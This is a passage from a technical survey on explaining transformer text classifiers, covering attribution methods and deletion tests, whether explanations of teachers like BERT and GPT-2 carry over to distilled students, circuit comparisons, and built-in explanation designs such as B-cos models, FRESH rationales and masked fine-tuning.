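- The question is about what happens when the input changes from its present value. The score of 1 is a correct answer to a different question, namely how much the output differs from the baseline.

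The result is a worst case, so it doesn't establish that integrated gradients mislead analysts about DistilBERT in practice. But attributions can mislead, as in the "not bad" example, where the Shapley value of "bad" is negative even though deleting the word lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that analysts decide exactly what they want to know and then test it by running the model on changed inputs. For example, an analyst can test whether "dull" changed a verdict by replacing the word and rerunning the model, though the choice of replacement still affects the result.

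### Is a smaller student easier to explain?

DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT, so it might seem easier to explain. The best evidence for this is the overlap between training runs in Zafar and colleagues' study. The overlap was higher for DistilBERT than for BERT in all 16 combinations of method and dataset. It was higher for DistilRoBERTa than for RoBERTa in 12 of the 16, equal in one and lower in three.

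But stable explanations aren't necessarily faithful. A method that always chose the longest words would give identical explanations for every classifier. The greater overlap may also come from the training setup. Zafar and colleagues chose how many of the last transformer layers to fine-tune when optimising each classifier. The fewer layers they changed, the more the two versions of a classifier had in common.

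The student did not do better on their deletion test. They replaced tokens with an unknown-word token, starting with the highest-ranked, until the predicted class changed. The table shows the percentage of tokens they had to replace, so lower is better.

| Dataset | SHAP, BERT | SHAP, DistilBERT | Integrated gradients, BERT | Integrated gradients, DistilBERT | Random, BERT | Random, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
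| Financial headlines | 60 | 52 | 68 | 61 | 72 | 68 |
| SST-2 | 22 | 30 | 38 | 50 | 61 | 66 |
| IMDb | 10 | 11 | 39 | 46 | 58 | 63 |
| Biographies | 15 | 15 | 24 | 17 | 51 | 49 |

With integrated gradients, DistilBERT looks better than BERT on headlines and biographies, and worse on the two sets of film reviews. But even when the tokens were chosen at random, DistilBERT changed its answer sooner than BERT on headlines and biographies, and later on film reviews. At least part of the difference therefore reflects how easily each model changes its answer, regardless of the quality of the explanation. Edin and colleagues distrusted comparisons of raw deletion scores between models for the same reason. This problem also affects Firmawan and Darnoto's results, in which DistilBERT had the lowest deletion scores of the four models.

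Studies of model size without distillation are also inconclusive. Atanasova and colleagues found that a small convolutional network had the best faithfulness scores for seven of nine methods, ahead of BERT and an LSTM. They suggest this was because it was simpler, but they too compared deletion scores between models, and the networks differed in type as well as size. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, tested four sizes of DeBERTa. Larger models were more accurate, but LIME's explanations of them didn't agree better with human explanations. Heyen and colleagues suspect that LIME matches the model's internal processes less well as size increases, but agreement with people can't establish this because it measures plausibility.

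Training can also change how explanations look without changing a model's size. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) reports on classifiers trained with words that people had marked as reasons for a label. For DistilBERT and an even smaller model, this training made explanations more plausible and slightly reduced performance, while faithfulness scores stayed the same or improved. Results were similar for BERT-Large, which is larger than the BERT model that DistilBERT was trained to imitate.

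The student's one clear advantage is speed. An analyst can run about 1.6 times as many altered texts through DistilBERT as through BERT in the same time. The larger sample reduces the random error in LIME and SHAP, but not errors caused by unrealistic inputs or a poor baseline.

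## Does an explanation of the teacher also hold for its distilled student?

An explanation of BERT can be wrong for DistilBERT, even when both models give the same answer. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, and different computations can produce the same outputs. An analyst therefore has to check the explanation on the student too.

Suppose that every training review containing "dull" also contains "lifeless", and the reverse. Let *d* be 1 when "dull" is present and *l* be 1 when "lifeless" is present, and suppose the two models compute these scores:

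$$f_{\text{teacher}}=-2d,\qquad f_{\text{student}}=-2l$$

The teacher and student give the same score to every training review, so the distillation loss is zero. Yet occlusion correctly attributes the score entirely to "dull" in the teacher and to "lifeless" in the student. The teacher gives a new review that contains only "dull" a score of −2, while the student gives it 0.

If a teacher and its student gave the same output for every possible input, including texts with words removed, their occlusion scores and Shapley values would match, because those methods use only outputs. The two models could still reach their outputs through different internal steps, so a description of the teacher's attention heads might not fit the student.

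A distilled student can be nearly as accurate as its teacher and still disagree with it on many inputs. In an image experiment in *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), the teacher had 73.3% accuracy and the student 71.8%, but they chose the same class for only 81.2% of the images.

### Circuits for continuing a number sequence

A circuit is a small set of model components that together perform an identifiable computation. In a transformer, the components are attention heads and feed-forward networks. Haskins and Adams compared the circuits of GPT-2, a twelve-layer text generator, and its six-layer student DistilGPT-2. Both models had to continue a number sequence scattered through a text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2".

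They scored each model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. They then ablated the components one at a time, replacing each component's output with its average over prompts with corrupted sequences so that it no longer carried information about the sequence in the prompt. They counted a component as part of the circuit if ablating it reduced the logit difference by at least 20%.

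The circuits account for most of the behaviour in both models. Ablating everything else reduced the logit difference by 19% in GPT-2 and 20% in DistilGPT-2. Ablating only the circuit reduced it from 6.12 to −0.28 in GPT-2 and from 3.75 to −0.31 in DistilGPT-2, so both models gave the wrong number a slightly higher logit.

Haskins and Adams inferred the main heads' roles from their attention patterns. They checked these roles by copying a head's output on an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt and measuring how far this restored the correct answer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each model lost without each head. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

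| Role of the head | GPT-2 | Loss | DistilGPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | Layer 1, head 5 | 28% | None found | n/a |
| Detects numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves numbers to the last position | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Finds the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

Three of the four roles survived in DistilGPT-2, but with changes. In GPT-2, the head that finds the next number ranks the correct number among its top five tokens for 87% of prompts and the last given number for 59%. The matching head in DistilGPT-2 does the same job with much less copying, ranking the correct number in its top five for 97% of prompts and the last given number for 4%.

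The feed-forward networks changed too. Those in GPT-2's layers 9 and 10 both resemble the one in DistilGPT-2's layer 4, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 means that their activations vary in the same main directions. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student merged the two networks. The similarities alone would be modest evidence of this, but the correct number also first emerges at these layers in both models. Another network, in GPT-2's layer 8, pushes the output towards the wrong number, and DistilGPT-2 has no clear counterpart. A complete explanation of GPT-2 would include that network and so would be wrong about DistilGPT-2.

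### Students depend more on single components

Haskins and Adams repeated the ablations on BERT and DistilBERT, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron, a student with half of Llama's layers. The table gives the average loss from ablating one component.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Minitron | 0.84% | 2.20% |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.06% | 12.24% |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26% | 16.89% |

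Each student has half as many components as its teacher, so spreading the same work across them would roughly double the average loss. The actual increases were 2.6 to 4 times, so the students seem to have fewer backups. Haskins and Adams infer that students may also perform worse on unfamiliar inputs. This is plausible, but they tested only damage to the model's components and did not change its inputs.

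An explanation of a teacher may not hold for its student, even when the components it describes have close matches there. In the comparison of BERT with DistilBERT, the feed-forward networks in the last layers of the two models have a similarity of 0.93, but ablating BERT's removes 77% of the logit difference, while ablating DistilBERT's removes only 5%.

Distillation only partly preserved other parts of BERT. One BERT head links each number in the sequence to all the earlier ones, while its counterpart in DistilBERT links each number only to the one just before. DistilBERT also depends more on its version of the head, losing 100% of its logit difference without it, compared with 7% for BERT.

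But neither model continues sequences well. On 100 prompts, BERT's logit difference was 1.17 and DistilBERT's was 0.49. On a larger sample, DistilBERT's was −0.17. Percentages of such small differences are unreliable, and a model that can barely continue a sequence may not have a distinct circuit for it. Nobody has made the same comparison for sentiment, the task developers mostly use DistilBERT for.

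Finding and comparing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also proposed an automatic alignment score:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k\,\bigl(1-|t_k-u_k|\bigr)$$

The method pairs each of the teacher's *n* components with the most similar component in the student. For pair *k*, *s*<sub>k</sub> is the similarity, and *t*<sub>k</sub> and *u*<sub>k</sub> are the importance of the teacher's and the student's component for the task, scaled so that each model's most important component has a value of 1. On the number task, the score was 0.98 for Llama and Minitron, 0.95 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.89 for the BERT pair.

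The score can be high even when an explanation doesn't carry over. Suppose 95 of a teacher's 100 components are irrelevant to a task and each has an identical, equally irrelevant partner in the student. The score is then 0.95 even if the five components that perform the task have no counterpart in the student. Something like this may have happened on a task where the model must choose the right name. The GPT-2 pair scored 0.92, although GPT-2 performs that task reliably and DistilGPT-2 fails it.

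### One circuit that collapsed and one that survived

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) studied the name task in more detail. A typical prompt is "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 favoured the right name in 94.8% of 1,000 prompts and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the student systematically favours the repeated name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour names that appear more often, but they didn't test this.

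Earlier researchers had traced GPT-2's answer to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its last stage consists of name-mover heads, which attend to the name that appears only once and copy it to the output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched DistilGPT-2 for heads that do the same and found none. The attention patterns of some candidates correlated with those of a name-mover head at up to 0.78, but none favoured the right name. Haskins and Adams reported a loose match, a head that attends to the right name much more weakly than GPT-2's name-mover heads do. The two studies disagree about whether DistilGPT-2 retains a remnant of the circuit, but both found that it can't do the task.

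In another task, the models complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is correct. GPT-2 gave the correct endings a total probability of 0.855 on average, and DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750, which is 87.7% of the teacher's figure. GPT-2's accuracy was 94.0%, and DistilGPT-2's was 87.3%.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2, which helps compare the years, closely matches head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2, with an average correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns. The same two heads find the next number in the sequence task, which is independent evidence that they have related functions. The attention correlation alone would not be enough, because the name task produced fairly high correlations between heads with different functions. Two early heads that encode the starting year also kept most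 of their effect. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not trace the whole chain from these heads to the output, and they acknowledge that the claim that the mechanism survives distillation is incomplete without it.

They suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's six layers. Copying may explain some of the matches more simply. DistilGPT-2 started with weights copied from alternate layers of GPT-2, and copying a layer keeps its heads in order. In the table of number-sequence heads, all three survivors have the same head number in both models, as they would if the student had inherited them. A student that started from random weights might resemble its teacher less. But copying cannot explain everything. GPT-2's layer 9 also contains two name-mover heads, and if the student inherited that layer, it either lost their function in training or lacked the other heads they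 depend on.

The study covers one pair of models and two circuits. All the prompts came from templates, 15 for the names and one for the years, so the circuits might behave differently in ordinary text. Neither this study nor Haskins and Adams's included a six-layer model trained without a teacher, so the results can't separate the effects of distillation from those of having fewer layers.

The collapse on the name task is also weaker evidence about explanations than its size suggests, because an account of how GPT-2 gets the right answer can't apply to a model that gets it wrong. The number and year tasks are more informative because both GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 usually succeed at them. On those tasks, the general account of the teacher's method also applied to the student, but the account of which parts mattered, and how much, did not.

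### Attributions after ordinary distillation

Most direct comparisons of attributions involve image models. Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, distilled an image classifier with 14.7 million parameters into one with 2.8 million. They took images that both models classified correctly, divided them into regions and counted how often the teacher's and student's scores for the most important regions had the same sign. The signs agreed 68.3% of the time for SHAP, 50.1% for LIME and 56.1% for Grad-CAM, an image method that uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse heat map.

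These seemingly low figures are hard to interpret. Unrelated explanations would agree half the time if positive and negative scores were equally common, and the paper doesn't specify how it normalised the counts. It also doesn't compare the student with a separately trained copy of the teacher. Some disagreement is normal even without distillation, since two training runs of the same BERT classifier shared only 53% to 69% of their top-ranked words. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite an experiment with a better comparison, in which the Grad-CAM maps of distilled students were closer to the teacher's than those of an independently trained model. Ordinary distillation therefore seems to teach the student to respond to some of the same features as the teacher.

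Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, asked whether distillation passes on the coarse and fine detail of a teacher's visual explanations equally well. They used Grad-CAM for the coarse maps and Guided Grad-CAM, which adds pixel-level detail, for the fine ones. One measure was the share of a map's total heat that falls inside the object's outline. Compared with the undistilled student, the distilled student had a higher share for coarse maps in nine of twelve teacher-student pairs and a lower share for fine maps in seven. They conclude that distillation passes on the general area a model focuses on more readily than the detail.

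The results support this only weakly. The undistilled ResNet-34 student has a coarse score of 0.063 in one experiment and 0.0915 in another. Its distilled versions scored about 0.083 in the first experiment, which is 32% above the first undistilled score but 9% below the second. Fine-grained attribution rose in five of the twelve pairs, although the abstract states that it fell in every configuration. A more consistent result is that all four of ResNet-34's scores fell as its training gave more weight to the teacher's outputs and less to the correct labels.

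None of these scores measures similarity to the teacher. One small vision transformer's fine-detail score fell from 0.069 to 0.032 after distillation, but its teacher also scored 0.032, so the drop may reflect greater similarity to the teacher rather than a loss of quality. The scores don't measure faithfulness either. If a model recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful heat map should highlight the water and would score poorly.

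### Training students to match explanations

Since ordinary distillation doesn't guarantee matching explanations, some researchers add the match to the training objective. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AD-KD*, did this for text, with a BERT teacher and six-layer students the size of DistilBERT. For each text, their method calculates token attributions for every possible class in both models, scales them to the same overall size and penalises the difference. The full loss is

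$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

where the three terms compare the student with the correct labels, the teacher's outputs and the teacher's attributions.

Wu and colleagues describe the attributions as integrated gradients, but to save computation they used only one step. Their formula then evaluates the gradient only at the actual text:

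$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is gradient times input with padding tokens as the baseline *x*′, without the averaging that defines integrated gradients. The method also discards signs, so the student learns which words affect the teacher's prediction but not whether they raise or lower it.

The extra term raised the average score on the development sets of eight GLUE tasks from 81.6 with ordinary distillation to 83.4, close to the teacher's 84.1. On the test sets, it raised the average from 78.6 to 79.6. Training took 1.2 to 3 times as long. The gap between teacher and student attributions followed the same trend on new texts as on training texts, so the students had not merely memorised the teacher's attributions for the training texts. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the attributions were faithful to the student.

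Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a similar idea for images:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}+\lambda\,\bigl[1-\cos(E_T,E_S)\bigr]$$

*E*<sub>T</sub> and *E*<sub>S</sub> are the teacher's and student's heat maps for the class the teacher predicted, and the cosine is 1 when they have the same pattern. Agreement between the models' predictions rose from 55.5% to 61.7% with 50 training images per class, but only from 81.2% to 81.6% with the full dataset. The teacher's explanations seem to help most when much of its behaviour can't be inferred from its outputs on the available images.

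They also tested whether students learned to use the right evidence. In the training pictures, water birds always appeared on water and land birds on land, so a student could succeed by looking at the background. The teacher had learned from human guidance to look at the bird. When the backgrounds were swapped in the test pictures, one type of student scored 22.3% with ordinary distillation and 36.0% with matched explanations. Matching explanations therefore changed what the student responded to, but it still got most of these pictures wrong, and guessing between the two classes would have scored about 50%.

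### Training students to match circuits

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained students to match the inner workings of selected attention heads in the teacher. The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion. One task was to keep track of which object is in which box. Earlier researchers had already found a circuit for this task.

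The method first pairs each student head with a teacher head whose ablation has a similar effect. The training loss then adds a penalty for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}\bigl(1-\mathrm{CKA}\bigr)$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two components organise a set of inputs. It is 1 if both components represent the same inputs as similar to one another, even when their internal vectors have different lengths.

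The pairing rule is crude because it subtracts each ablated model's performance from the student's original accuracy, even when the ablated model is the teacher. On the box task, the larger student began at 0.72 and the teacher at 0.85. If ablating a student head lowers accuracy by 0.02, the best match is a teacher head whose ablation leaves the teacher at 0.70, a drop of 0.15. A minor head in the student can therefore be paired with a major one in the teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is heuristic.

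The method still worked better than the alternatives. The larger student reached an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.77 when the researchers trained the same heads on the teacher's answers alone. Matching whole layers gave 0.79, and pairing the heads at random gave 0.63, which was worse than no training. The improvement therefore doesn't come from simply adding a penalty.

Wadhwa and colleagues then checked whether the smaller student had acquired the teacher's mechanism:

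| Measure on new prompts | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained to match heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of the heads' causal effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA is the weakest evidence, because the training aimed directly at it. The causal effects are more convincing. Interventions on the heads showed that those that mattered most in the teacher now tended to matter most in the student. A correlation of 0.55 still leaves many differences, so even this student would need its own explanation. The method also requires a teacher whose circuit for the task is known and a student that can already do the task to some extent.

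### Similar to the teacher or true of the student

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call distillation faithful when the student's behavior and explanations match the teacher's. This differs from an explanation being faithful to the model it explains, because a student's attributions can match the teacher's perfectly and still describe the student inaccurately.

Let *x* be 1 when a word is present and 0 when padding replaces it, and suppose the models compute

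$$t(x)=x,\qquad s(x)=x^2-x+1$$

Teacher *t* and student *s* both have an output of 1 and a slope of 1 when the word is present. Gradient times input therefore gives the word a score of 1 in both, and a method like AD-KD would have nothing to correct. But removing the word lowers the teacher's output to 0 and leaves the student's at 1, so the score correctly predicts the effect of removal for the teacher but not for the student.

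The teacher's and student's attributions can also differ and both be right, as in the example of "dull" and "lifeless". Comparing them can help show whether the student makes its predictions for the same reasons as the teacher. To test whether an explanation describes the student, the analyst has to intervene on the student, for example by deleting words from its input. The swapped backgrounds and the interventions on Llama's heads are such tests, and they are better evidence about those students than any similarity between heat maps.

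### Students that people can read

Another option is to distil the teacher into a model that people can read directly, so the student's explanation doesn't have to match the teacher's. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, tried this with students made of logic gates. The first layer turns measurements into yes-or-no conditions. The next layers combine these in pairs with operations such as AND and OR, and the last layer counts the votes for each class.

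In one example, a logic network for diagnosing hepatitis C used only four of the twelve measurements. It classified a patient as diseased by eight votes to seven, and Suh and Jha traced the votes for disease to conditions on three blood values, such as an alkaline phosphatase level above 40.62. These conditions explain the logic network's classification, but not why the teacher would have made the same one.

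Suh and Jha tested the method on 20 datasets, using ordinary neural networks as teachers. They report gains of up to 15 percentage points over logic networks trained without a teacher, but they tried four ways of distilling and highlight the best result for each dataset. Averaged over the 20 datasets, the four ways changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.9 points. On letter recognition, the best distilled student reached 75.5%, while its teacher reached 97.0%. On two datasets, distilled students beat their teachers, which Suh and Jha take as a sign that distillation does more than transfer the teacher's decision rule.

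The smallest distilled network needs 9 operations to classify a case, but the largest needs 1,908, far more than a person could follow. All 20 datasets are tabular and none of the teachers was a transformer, so the study doesn't show whether a logic network could learn to classify reviews from a model like BERT.

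## Which architectures build word-level explanations into the model?

Some language models score each input word or select some of the words, and people can compare the result directly with a token attribution. B-cos language models make each logit an exact sum of word scores. Select-then-predict models choose a few words and classify the text from those alone. Some developers instead keep the architecture unchanged and train the model on incomplete texts, so that deleting words becomes a fair way to explain it.

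### The B-cos transformation

An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For an input vector *x* and a weight vector *w*, this sum equals

$$w^{\top}x=\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w)$$

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The output can be large because the weights match the input or simply because the weights are large. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, ruled out large weights as a cause. They scale the weight vector to length 1, written ŵ, and raise the cosine to a power *B*:

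$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\|x\|\;|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B}\;\mathrm{sgn}\bigl(\cos(x,\hat w)\bigr)$$

The function sgn keeps the sign of the cosine. The output cannot exceed the length of *x*, and it reaches that length only if the weights point in the same direction as the input.

The exponent *B* controls how much a poor match reduces a unit's output. With *B* = 1, cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 give outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 times the length of *x*. With *B* = 2, they give 0.81 and 0.25 times that length. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. Böhle and colleagues demonstrated this on two clusters of points, one of which was the target. Moving the other cluster changed the best weights for an ordinary linear classifier, but with a high *B* the weights pointed at the target cluster both before and after the move.

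Since ‖*x*‖ cos(*x*, ŵ) is just ŵ<sup>⊤</sup>*x*, the same unit is also a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=w(x)^{\top}x,\qquad w(x)=|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w$$

### Why removing the biases matters

A layer of such units multiplies its input by a matrix, and a stack of *L* layers multiplies it by *L* matrices in turn. Their product is a single matrix:

$$f(x)=W_L(a_L)\cdots W_2(a_2)\,W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x$$

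Here *a*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the input to layer ℓ. B-cos networks have no biases, so *W*(*x*)*x* accounts for the whole logit. With biases, two layers would compute *W*₂(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = *W*₂*W*₁*x* + *W*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂, and the last two terms don't come from any word. An analyst would have to ignore them or divide them among the words by some rule, as DecompX does.

The other parts of a transformer fit the same pattern. BERT's activation function multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number. Attention multiplies vectors by attention weights. Adding a layer's input to its output is the same as adding the identity matrix to the layer's matrix. A token's score is its embedding, which includes position information, multiplied by the part of *W*(*x*) that connects it to the logit. All the tokens' scores add up to the logit.

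An ordinary ReLU network can be rewritten in a similar way. But *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the method to graph networks, points out that the resulting weights don't generally show how well the network's learned patterns match the input. The claim that B-cos explanations are readable therefore depends on the pressure to align weights with inputs as well as on the exact sum.

### Converting DistilBERT

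Böhle and colleagues worked with images. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, adapted the method to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They start with the pre-trained model, before anyone has fine-tuned it for a task, and make these changes:

- They replace every linear transformation with a B-cos one, using *B* = 1.5 and starting from the original weights.
- They delete all biases, including those in the normalisation steps.
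- They delete the activation function in the classification head. BERT's head uses the function tanh, and the equivalent multiplier, tanh(*x*)/*x*, causes numerical trouble near zero.

They then fine-tune the altered model on labelled texts for five epochs (passes through the data), so it adapts to the new architecture and learns the task at the same time. They also replace the usual loss, which depends only on the differences between logits, with binary cross-entropy, which scores each logit separately. The model therefore has to produce a high logit for the correct class, which requires well-aligned weights.

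Wang and colleagues tried other orders of training with BERT on IMDb reviews. The combined method took about 3,700 training steps, compared with at least 5,300 for learning the task and adapting to the architecture separately. Twenty epochs of extra training on Wikipedia before fine-tuning raised accuracy from 89.9% to 91.8%, but took about ten times as many steps in all. An ordinary BERT still did better, at 94.1%.

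On a hate-speech dataset, accuracy was 78.6% at *B* = 1, 79.2% at 1.25, 78.1% at 1.5 and 73.6% at 2.5. Higher values of *B* concentrated the explanation on fewer words. That makes it easier to read, but at high values most tokens score close to zero, so the scores no longer rank them well.

### What an exact sum leaves out

The matrix *W*(*x*) depends on the whole input, so deleting a word changes the weights on all the others. For example, let a single unit have inputs *x* = (3, 4), with ŵ = (1, 0) and *B* = 2. The input has length 5 and its cosine with ŵ is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The weights *w*(*x*) are (0.6, 0), which gives the inputs scores of 1.8 and 0. These add up to the output exactly. Yet setting the second input to zero raises the output by 1.2, to 3, even though that input's score was 0, because the remaining input points in the same direction as ŵ.

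Gradient times input gives scores of about 2.95 and −1.15 here. They also add up to 1.8, and they do show that the second input lowers the output. But gradients did worse in a full B-cos BERT, where comprehensiveness fell from 59.7% to 44.9% when Wang and colleagues used them instead of *W*(*x*).

The same problem can arise between words, because the calculation of *W*(*x*)*x* treats the attention weights as constants, as one version of LRP does. If a B-cos model handles "not bad" by letting "not" change the attention on "bad", "not" gets no credit, even though deleting it reverses the prediction.

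Some models do have scores that predict deletion exactly. Gao and colleagues group B-cos networks with generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each input:

$$f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

If a model adds up one term per word and an absent word contributes zero, deleting a word changes the output by exactly that word's term. Such a model cannot represent "not" reversing "bad", because no term depends on two words. A B-cos model can represent the reversal, but its scores apply only to the text as it stands, so an analyst who wants to know what would happen without "not" has to delete it and run the model again.

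### Selecting words before predicting

A select-then-predict model avoids dividing up credit. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. The program draws a selection *z* from these probabilities, with 1 for each word it keeps and 0 for the rest. The predictor then sees only the selected words. Training minimises the average of this cost over the possible selections:

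$$\|\mathrm{pred}(z,x)-y\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction, where *y* is the correct answer. The λ₁ term penalises every selected word. The λ₂ term penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, so it favours phrases. Selecting three consecutive words in the middle of a text produces two switches, while selecting three scattered words produces six. The selector is trained without labels showing which words are right.

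A text of 100 words has 2<sup>100</sup> possible selections, too many to average over. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few at a time and estimated the gradient for the selector as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\mathrm{cost}(z)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)\bigr]$$

Following this gradient downhill makes expensive selections less probable.

The method was tested on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The tests used recurrent networks, which read text word by word, instead of transformers. For appearance, the model selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that people had marked as about appearance. The corresponding figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A model that chose words by attention scored 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

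These figures measure agreement with human annotators, and they depend on how the researchers prepared the data. Reviewers who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell too, so a model could predict the smell rating from words about taste. A faithful rationale would then select those words and disagree with the annotators, who marked the words about smell. Lei and colleagues reduced this problem by training on reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

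According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), the design ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. This is true of the predictor, which receives only those words, but not of the whole system, because the selector processes the full text. Deleting an unselected word from the original text and rerunning both networks may therefore change the selection and the prediction. The selector can also encode its own classification in its choice of words, a problem known from other jointly trained systems.

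### FRESH

Joint training is also unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that Lei and colleagues' method needed a long search for good settings and tended to select either the whole text or nothing. Their alternative, FRESH, trains its parts separately:

1. A support model learns the task from full texts, and an ordinary post-hoc method scores the words for it. Jain and colleagues used gradients or attention.
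2. An extractor turns the scores into a rationale by keeping either the top-scoring words or the passage with the highest total score.
3. A new predictor learns the task from the rationales alone, and it sees only rationales when in use.

The post-hoc scores don't have to be faithful to the support model. Even if attention misrepresents how that model works, the predictor can only use the words it receives. FRESH therefore guarantees which words the predictor had available, but nothing about the support model or any other classifier trained on full texts.

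Jain and colleagues used BERT-type models throughout, including in their version of Lei and colleagues' method. The table shows macro F1, averaged over five training runs, for the best variant of each method. FRESH had four variants and the older method had two, so FRESH had more chances to score well.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence reviews (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
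| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Answers about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH loses little on long film reviews but nine points on single sentences, where 20% of the text is only three or four words. It is also more consistent than the older method, with single-sentence scores that ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 across runs, compared with 0.47 to 0.84.

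A good score doesn't show that FRESH found the most important words. In a study, people judged a film review's sentiment correctly 92% of the time from a FRESH passage alone, and 84% of the time from a random passage of the same length. Random passages did this well because film reviews repeat their verdict so often.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot show why it selected a rationale or how the predictor uses it. If the rationale is "not bad", the user knows that the predictor received both words, but not whether it treated "not" as reversing "bad". A rationale also treats all the selected words alike, whereas token attribution gives each word a score. A developer could use DistilBERT as the predictor and apply a post-hoc method to it, but would need to test the resulting scores like any others.

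### Fine-tuning on masked text

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned classifiers on masked texts to make deletion tests fair. Hase and colleagues had also trained on masked texts, but Madsen's team varied how much they masked. They left half the texts in each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each of the others. The model learned to predict the label from the remaining tokens.

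In tests with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, accuracy on complete texts did not fall, although training sometimes took about twice as many epochs and occasionally failed on two artificial datasets. When every token was masked, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common class, which is the best anyone could expect. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

Madsen and colleagues also checked whether texts masked according to each explanation produced unusual internal vectors, since this deliberate masking differs from the random masking in training. After masked fine-tuning, the texts nearly always passed, with exceptions on a few datasets when every token was masked. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar to the model, because a statistical test can miss a real difference.

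They then tested the explanations by masking the top-ranked tokens a few at a time and recalculating the scores after each step. The table shows how much lower performance was than with random masking, averaged over all levels of masking and multiplied by 100. Signed scores distinguish words that support a class from words that oppose it.

| Method on RoBERTa-base | Single-sentence reviews (SST-2) | Questions about artificial stories (bAbI-2) |
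|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion, sign removed | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Beam search looks directly for the masking order that lowers performance most. On film reviews, gradient × input did worse than random even on this specially trained model, so the training doesn't make every explanation faithful.

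Signed methods have an advantage over unsigned ones in these scores. An explanation that immediately reduced the model to its performance with no words would score about 30 on either dataset, but signed methods can score higher by masking only the evidence for the correct answer. In "a dull but touching film", for example, masking "touching" leaves "dull", and the model may switch to the wrong class.

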